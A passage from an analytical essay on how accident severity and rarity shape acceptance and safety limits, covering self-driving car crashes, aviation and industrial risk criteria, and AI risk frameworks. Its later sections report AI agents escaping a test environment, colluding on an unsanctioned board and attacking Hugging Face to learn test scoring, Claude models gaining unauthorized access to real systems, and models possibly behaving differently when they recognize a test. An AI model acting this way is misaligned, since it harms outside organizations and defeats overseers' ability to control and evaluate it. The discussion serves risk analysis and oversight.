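In the other kind, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Here participants blamed the person more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. A machine that was steering got 68 points of blame when another machine was supposed to step in, but 57 for the same action when a person was.

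Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's driving doesn't explain why they excused it. The effect didn't extend to a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. There, participants blamed people and machines similarly when both chose badly.

Much of the apparent conflict with the other experiments can be explained by whether a person in the car could also have prevented the crash. In Chu and colleagues' stories, only one driver was in control, and people were harsher on the machine. In Awad and colleagues' stories with two mistakes, there was also a human driver to blame. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology in such cases. Rachlinski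 and Wistrich's study of judges suggests that courts may do the opposite when the car drives itself.

When only one driver was at fault, Awad and colleagues found no significant difference in blame between people and machines, while Liu and Du found that the machine was blamed slightly more. The difference in Liu and Du's study was small, and could have arisen because the study compared a machine's malfunction with a person's lapse of attention.

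Blame also differs from judged severity. Someone can think a crash is worse because a machine was involved and still hold the human supervisor responsible. A company may therefore escape most of the blame for an accident but find that people no longer want its cars on the road.

### Does one failure count against every algorithm?

An accident can reduce acceptance of other autonomous systems because people don't blame only the one that failed. Across 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalize from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another.

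In one experiment, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was about the same size among people who worked or had trained in technology when they read a similar story.

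Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as much alike, as they often do with groups they don't belong to. They tested this by telling some participants that different states used different contractors, whose algorithms had very little in common:

| What participants read | Another algorithm will fail (1–7) | Another person will fail (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how similar they are | 5.3 | 4.4 |
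| They have very little in common | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The gap almost vanished, which would be surprising if participants simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard. It also vanished when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. In that case, participants thought a mistake was slightly less likely (4.3) than when a person worked alone (4.6), but the difference was not statistically significant.

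These beliefs affected what people said they would do. Some parents had read about an algorithm's failure and others about a person's. When it came to family benefits in their own state, the first group was less willing to apply to an algorithm than the second group was to apply to a person. However, nobody in the study gave up real benefits.

Generalizing in this way is sometimes reasonable. An algorithm in Kentucky might come from the same supplier as the one in Arkansas, or have learned from similar data, whereas one official's carelessness is little evidence that another is careless. The experiments show that people generalize more from algorithms, but can't show whether people generalize too much.

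All of these stories described wrong calculations, and none varied how much harm the errors did. A death might make people generalize further or look more closely at the company responsible.

### Uber in 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Federal investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and brake, was looking at her phone.

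Both drivers had failed, and the law treated them much as Awad and colleagues' participants would have. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The investigators spread responsibility more widely, naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause but also criticizing Uber for doing too little about its operators' complacency.

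Uber avoided prosecution but still gave up its self-driving programme. It stopped testing on public roads immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state eight days later. Uber resumed road testing on a small scale that December, then sold the self-driving unit in 2020, when the unit's cost was also a reason to sell.

One fatal accident is strong evidence about a system with a short record. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles at the time of the crash. American traffic averages about one death per 84 million miles, so if the cars had been as safe as the average American driver, the chance of a death in that distance was about 3.5%. If they had been ten times as dangerous, it was about 30%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the crash should have put the probability of the second at about 90% afterwards.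 The same accident after a billion safe miles would have been very weak evidence.

That calculation applies only to Uber's cars. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia nevertheless suspended tests on public roads within days, the kind of ripple effect Kasperson and colleagues describe. Arizona's officials did distinguish between companies and let Waymo continue. Waymo opened a paid taxi service around Phoenix before the end of the year.

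The crash may have reduced acceptance more because the car failed at something human drivers find easy, recognizing a woman with a bicycle. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) suggest that people treat an AI's failure at an easy task as strong evidence of its overall ability.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Then it tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

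Many people could have forgiven the initial collision. The dragging was harder to forgive, because almost any human driver would have known that someone might be under the car. The dragging also revealed a fault that every car in the fleet shared.

When Cruise staff met officials the next day, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some of these meetings. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

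Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to federal safety regulators over incomplete crash reports, and another $500,000 after admitting to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

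Cruise's concealment probably did as much damage as the crash. A regulator can judge a known fault and order a repair, but if a company leaves out the worst part of an accident, people have reason to doubt all its other figures, including its failure rate. Kasperson and colleagues list "the managers are concealing the risks" among the messages that give an event high signal value. We can't know whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been frank. Officials were worried before the company misled them, and it had already agreed in August to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

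### Fear of riding before and after the two crashes

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly surveys drivers about fully self-driving cars. The wording of its questions has changed over the years, so the fairest comparisons are between surveys close together in time.

| Survey | Afraid to ride in one | Crash shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber, March 2018 |
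| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

Fear rose by 10 points after the Uber crash, but it had fallen by 15 points during 2017 without any event of similar importance, so the rise may not be due to the crash. A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in a crash in California five days after Herzberg's death, and the survey doesn't isolate the effect of either crash.

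Fear did not rise after the Cruise crash. The largest increase in the later surveys, 13 points, came in the year before it. Perhaps people learned something from the first death that they didn't learn from a later injury, or perhaps those likely to be frightened already were. Cruise still lost its permits. A severe accident can apparently end a company's operations without much change in public opinion, because regulators and investors decide sooner than the public does.

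### Waymo's long record and small incidents

Waymo kept its permits when Cruise lost them, and in March 2024 a California regulator let it expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. It reported about 50,000 paid rides a week that May and 250,000 a week one year later. Some of this growth came from adding cars and cities, so it doesn't measure demand alone. Still, hundreds of thousands of people were choosing to ride while most drivers told AAA they were afraid to.

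By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo bases its claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes on those miles, but they are still too few to show much about deaths, since average American traffic would produce only about one and a half deaths over that distance. Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, but acceptance seems to depend partly on who caused them. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. No campaign to take Waymo off the road followed.

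In October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for local voters to be able to ban robotaxis. Engineers would rate the accident as minor, but the cat had a name and a photograph, and some residents had objected to the cars for years. The story therefore had both the symbols and the organized groups that Kasperson and colleagues consider important.

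Other incidents were better evidence about safety. After Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, federal regulators investigated, and in December 2025 the company recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles. The following month, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash to regulators and said in a published account that the car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14.

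That was very different from Cruise's behaviour, and Waymo continued to operate while regulators investigated. But the child was not badly hurt, so the comparison can't show how much Waymo gained from being open, or what would happen if one of its cars killed a child and was clearly at fault.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most prominent failure of AI agents so far hurt nobody physically. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A report by the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying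 to learn how the test was scored.

This incident did modest direct damage, but its signal value was much higher because it showed large numbers of agents working together in a way that nobody had authorized. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that neither company knew about the hacking at first. Cruise had known about its worst failure and left it out. OpenAI's failure to notice may be more worrying to anyone who relies on a developer to stop an agent in time.

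OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No human operator was in a position to stop the agents, so nobody could take the blame as Uber's operator had, and the state sued the developer directly.

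The effect on public opinion is much harder to find. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The poll had about 1,300 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so a change of this size could easily be chance. Both polls also came after the break-in, so they don't compare opinion before and after it.

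A Pew Research Center survey from the month before the break-in provides a baseline, but no later figure to compare it with. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, reports that 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and describes scepticism as "skyrocketing". But Pew had already found 52% in the summer of 2023. Most of the increase came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure then stayed roughly level for three years.

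Even a sharp rise after July would not have shown how much the break-in mattered, because other events could also have contributed. The September poll came shortly after a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Kasperson and colleagues give a resignation on grounds of conscience as an example of an event with high signal value. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. People were also arguing about jobs and data centres, and an election was six weeks away.

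The questions were also about AI in general. To measure how the break-in affected acceptance of agents, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people in June and August whether they would let an agent act on their computer, and to record which of them had heard about the Hugging Face break-in in the meantime.

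## How safety rules tie permitted frequency to severity

Regulators can't wait for public opinion to settle before deciding whether a dangerous machine may operate. In aviation, the chemical industry and dam safety, they have set limits on how often a failure may happen at each level of harm. Liu and colleagues asked people in South Korea and China much the same question, but with regulatory limits, someone also has to show that a machine meets them.

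### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems into five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, gives a maximum average rate for each:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
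| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit applies separately to each type of failure. The FAA asks only for a rate "on the order of" one in a billion, which can mean a rate up to three times as high.

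The limit of one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 types of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

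The safety limit is based on an old accident rate, a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it have had an acceptable service record.

This scale gives severity more weight between classes than within one. Suppose a hazardous failure kills one passenger and a catastrophic one kills 150. The permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 while the deaths rise by a factor of 150, so the exponent k in c / sᵏ is about 0.9, close to the value of 1 that corresponds to expected loss. Within the catastrophic class, k is zero, because a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 400.

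To be certified, an aircraft must meet the numerical limit and also have no single failure that could cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers therefore usually have to show that a catastrophe would require several failures at once. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of its two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one pump failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a shared design error, the rate is one in 10 million, which is 100 times too high. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes, including equipment mounted too close together, bird strikes and maintenance mistakes.

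Nobody can test every state that complex software might enter, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as part of the evidence that the software is safe. It expects a more rigorous process where a malfunction would do more harm.

### Limits by number of deaths

An accident at a chemical plant might kill one worker or 1,000 neighbours. Regulators of such sites often draw a line on a chart that shows how frequent accidents of each size may be. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, the limit is

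F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll rises. For a system with only one possible accident, this is the formula c / sᵏ with deaths as the measure of severity and a in place of k.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls the line risk neutral when a = 1. It calls the line risk averse when a = 2, because an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. In a 2003 overview of risk measures, Jonkman, van Gelder and Vrijling list Britain and Hong Kong among the places that have used a = 1, and the Netherlands and Denmark among those that have used a = 2.

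The British line comes from a single point. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety, proposed in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be intolerable if its frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Extending that point with a = 1 gives C = 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial sites had C = 0.001 and a = 2:

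| Deaths in one accident | British line (a = 1) | Dutch line (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

The Dutch limit is 100 times stricter for ten deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000. In practice the difference was smaller, because Dutch authorities treated the limit as a guide and could approve a site that exceeded it if they gave reasons.

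One argument for a = 2 is that large accidents cause indirect harm. If one large accident can ruin an industry or overwhelm every hospital in a region, its total harm rises faster than its death toll, and a calculation that includes the indirect harm can justify a steeper line without giving any death extra weight. This is a better argument than the usual one, that the public is especially averse to large accidents, because most of the experiments that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed did not find that aversion.

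Charts of this kind are also the most common criterion among authorities that use risk explicitly in decisions about dams, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in a hydropower journal.

### The three British bands

A limit on large accidents doesn't protect someone who lives beside a plant that could kill only one person. HSE divides individual risk into three bands. It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances. A risk below about one in a million is "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

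Between the two limits, a risk is tolerable only if the responsible organization has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The organization must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two clear examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

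The test for tolerating a risk gets stricter as the risk rises. In a diagram by the consultancy Risktec, a risk near the top of the middle band is tolerable only if reducing it is impracticable or the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Near the bottom of the band, a risk is tolerable if the cost of reducing it would exceed the improvement.

"Tolerable" is deliberately weaker than "acceptable." The Ministry of Defence's *ALARP & Tolerability Criteria* (2013) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible. Accepting a risk means taking it as it is. The bands therefore create a duty to keep reducing risk, whereas a survey respondent who marks a death rate "easy to accept" is only giving an opinion of that rate.

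Road crashes kill about one in 8,700 people in the United States each year. That rate would fall just inside Britain's unacceptable band if HSE's limit for the public applied to it, but HSE designed the limit for risks that industry imposes on others. Half of Liu and colleagues' Korean respondents would accept 2.2 deaths per million people a year from self-driving cars, which is close to the broadly acceptable level.

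### Whether such limits are arbitrary

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limits on accident frequency by death toll are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Under the British line, a hypothetical plant would fail if its only possible accident killed 100 people and happened once in 9,000 years, because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years. Its expected toll would be 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, with frequencies just below the line throughout. It would pass, although its expected toll would be about 0.074 deaths a year, nearly seven times as high.

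This happens because the test depends only on whether a system crosses the line at any point, not on how much risk lies below it. Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that with a = 1 every point on the line has the same product of frequency and deaths, so the line is consistent for systems with one possible accident. The inconsistency arises when a system can fail in several ways.

The result also depends on what counts as one system. Ten plants that each have a one in 20,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people would all meet the limit. If a regulator counted them as a single company, their combined chance would be one in 2,000, five times the limit. A robotaxi regulator would also have to decide whether to apply a limit to each car, each city or the whole fleet.

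Evans and Verlander would instead choose the option that minimizes expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents after weighting each death toll. This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to make an arbitrary choice about whether 100 deaths in one accident are 100 or 10,000 times as bad as one death.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, raises a different problem with lower cut-offs, such as one in a million. He argues that a fully rational regulator would have no use for them, because even a tiny risk is worth removing if removing it costs almost nothing. The best defence he finds is that real regulators lack the time and attention to analyse every hazard fully, so a cut-off can be justified even though it may lead to more mistakes than full analysis would.

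HSE responds similarly about its own figures, describing them as guidelines to be applied with common sense rather than rigid benchmarks. Users don't always treat them that way. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by British consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how such targets are conceived and used. In the British system, the duty to reduce risk still applies below the unacceptable limit, so setting that limit badly does less harm than it would if meeting it were enough.

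### The rule of three

Showing that a system meets a limit gets harder as the limit gets stricter. Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial and trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

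p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This means that a machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is that low.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100,000 trials a day |
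|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82 years |

If the machine fails once during the test, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs over 50% more trials to reach the same limit.

Because stricter limits apply to worse failures, severity also determines how much testing a system needs. A failure ten times as harmful requires ten times as many clean trials if k = 1, and 100 times as many if k = 2. Airliner manufacturers avoid flying 3 billion test hours by measuring the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to observe, and calculating how rarely the dangerous combinations should occur. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that this approach is not possible for software, because copies of a program share its mistakes and separately written versions may not fail independently.

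### What driven miles can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and calculated how far the cars would have to drive:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
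| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars, and would need other methods too.

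Waymo's robotaxis have since driven 127 million miles without a driver, far more than the table requires of a fleet with no injuries. Large improvements also take fewer miles to detect than small ones. If human drivers would have caused 30 serious-injury crashes over that distance, a 91% reduction would leave about three, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would show only that the death rate is below 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is twice the American average. To demonstrate the four- to fivefold improvement that Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted, a fleet would need to drive 1.0 to 1.3 billion miles without a death. Injury comparisons can substitute for that evidence only if injuries and deaths decrease together, which would not hold if a fault rarely caused crashes but made them deadly.

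### When clean trials don't count

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions match those of use, and that someone would notice a failure. Each of these can be false without any sign in the test results.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent trials. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 3,000 different tasks and runs each 1,000 times. If the agent always fails on a certain kind of task and never fails otherwise, the repetitions add no information. The developer has 3,000 useful trials rather than 3 million, so a test with no failures can rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 but not one in a million.

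Real failures do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its Claude models, mostly from testing and training, that found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems. That averages one incident per 120 million transcripts, but all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. A misconfiguration in those tests had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation.

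In a different test, the rate was about one in five. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of work, so neither is a general failure rate for Claude. A limit of one in a million is unclear unless it specifies the tasks, tools and safeguards it applies to.

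Systems and their operating conditions also change after testing. Waymo altered its software and added cities while it was collecting its 127 million miles, and AI developers replace their models every few months. Each new version strictly has no record of its own, and although the old record still provides some evidence about it, nobody has a reliable way to say how much.

Unlike a pump, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, even 3 million trials without a failure provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

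Undetected failures also weaken the evidence. If testers notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic overlooked its first three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 past test runs.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from each trial. A model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer might still have had a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers estimate this chance for each query in a modest test, look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries rises, and extend the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, including for behaviours such as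 helping with dangerous chemistry.

Estimating each query's chance of a dangerous answer improves on counting failures because near misses also provide information. If the worst query among 1,000 has a one in a million chance of a dangerous answer, and the worst among 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, a developer who has seen no failures still has reason to worry about a billion queries.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two other approaches on small models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and corrects for how rarely those inputs occur naturally. The second approach fits a curve to the model's internal activity and extends it. Both performed better than simple random testing, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

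All three methods need a known source of inputs, which real users, and especially attackers, do not provide. They also estimate the chance of an output that the researchers defined in advance, so they would not cover a new kind of failure.

### Severity without probability in AI rules

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. Most describe severity much more precisely than probability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It gives no number for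 how likely the incident has to be.

HSE, by contrast, set a limit of one in 5,000 years for an accident that kills 50 people. Extending HSE's line to 1,000 deaths gives a limit of one in 100,000 years. By the rule of three, a single system would need to run for 300,000 years without such an accident to show compliance with 95% confidence. An AI developer who adopted such a limit would therefore have to rely almost entirely on argument, rather than operating records, to show that a system met it.

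That is one reason companies have preferred capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers limits on risk itself more principled, because they address what people care about, but finds the risk too hard to estimate reliably. It recommends using risk limits to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and to justify which risks they accept, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

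Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, added recommendations for keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. Neither phrase has a number attached. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

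Developers increasingly offer a safety case instead of a number. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument that a safety case can make about an AI system: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

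Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. As Mowshowitz describes its core argument, Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after precautions. For each kind of misalignment (roughly, model behaviour that a fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable), it multiplies three terms:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that precautions fail to prevent

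This is expected loss with an extra factor for safeguards. But Anthropic describes the terms in words. For example, it calls unknown, severe misalignment that shows up across many situations "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". The FAA also uses words, but ties each to a range of rates. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean one in 100 and another takes it to mean one in 100,000, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 1,000.

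Anthropic's claims also depend on one another, much like two pumps that share a power supply. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour from its monitors, and Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of the other claims fail too. Multiplying several small probabilities therefore understates the risk, because one mistake would raise all of them at once. Partly for this reason, Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" although its individual claims implied "very low". Ten months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first such report, had rated the risk from weaker models "very low, but not fully negligible".

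### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

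In terms of the four kinds of safety case, METR accepted the argument from inability and doubted those from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability stops holding as models improve, so it gives no reason to expect the next model to be safe. A pump's failure rate, by contrast, helps predict how similar pumps will perform.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove passages. METR says that nothing was removed and that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

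About two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access to private data. The section covers AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of this risk, and had revised its wording since the previous report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

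Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. Sometimes that would be right, since a threshold written before anyone has seen the technology may be set at the wrong level. Aircraft manufacturers may think the same of a number that dates from Concorde, but they can't change it themselves.

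## What this implies for deploying AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents have no equivalent of the FAA's table of permitted failure rates, so each has to decide which failures to prevent first and how much to let an agent do. Research on acceptance helps them only indirectly, because very few experiments seem to vary both how often a software agent fails and how much harm its failures do. The closest is probably Liehner and colleagues' delivery game, which involved a vehicle and did not test rare failures. Most of what follows about people's reactions is therefore inferred from studies of cars, forecasts and laboratory tasks, though the arithmetic of expected loss applies directly to software.

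### Three failures with very different costs

Suppose a company's agent can fail in three ways. It can make a formatting slip, send a customer the wrong message, or destroy production data, meaning the live records the business runs on. With hypothetical figures, the expected loss per action is:

| Failure | Chance per action | Cost | Expected loss per action | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
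| Formatting slip | 1 in 50 | $5 | $0.10 | 97.6% |
| Wrong message | 1 in 2,000 | $500 | $0.25 | 2.4% |
| Destroyed production data | 1 in 1 million | $2 million | $2.00 | 0.005% |
| Total | about 1 in 49 | | $2.35 | 100% |

Nearly all the failures are slips, but destroyed data accounts for 85% of the expected loss. Halving the slips would cut the agent's failure rate almost in half and save 5 cents per action. Backups that limit the data loss to $20,000 would save $1.98 per action without changing the failure rate.

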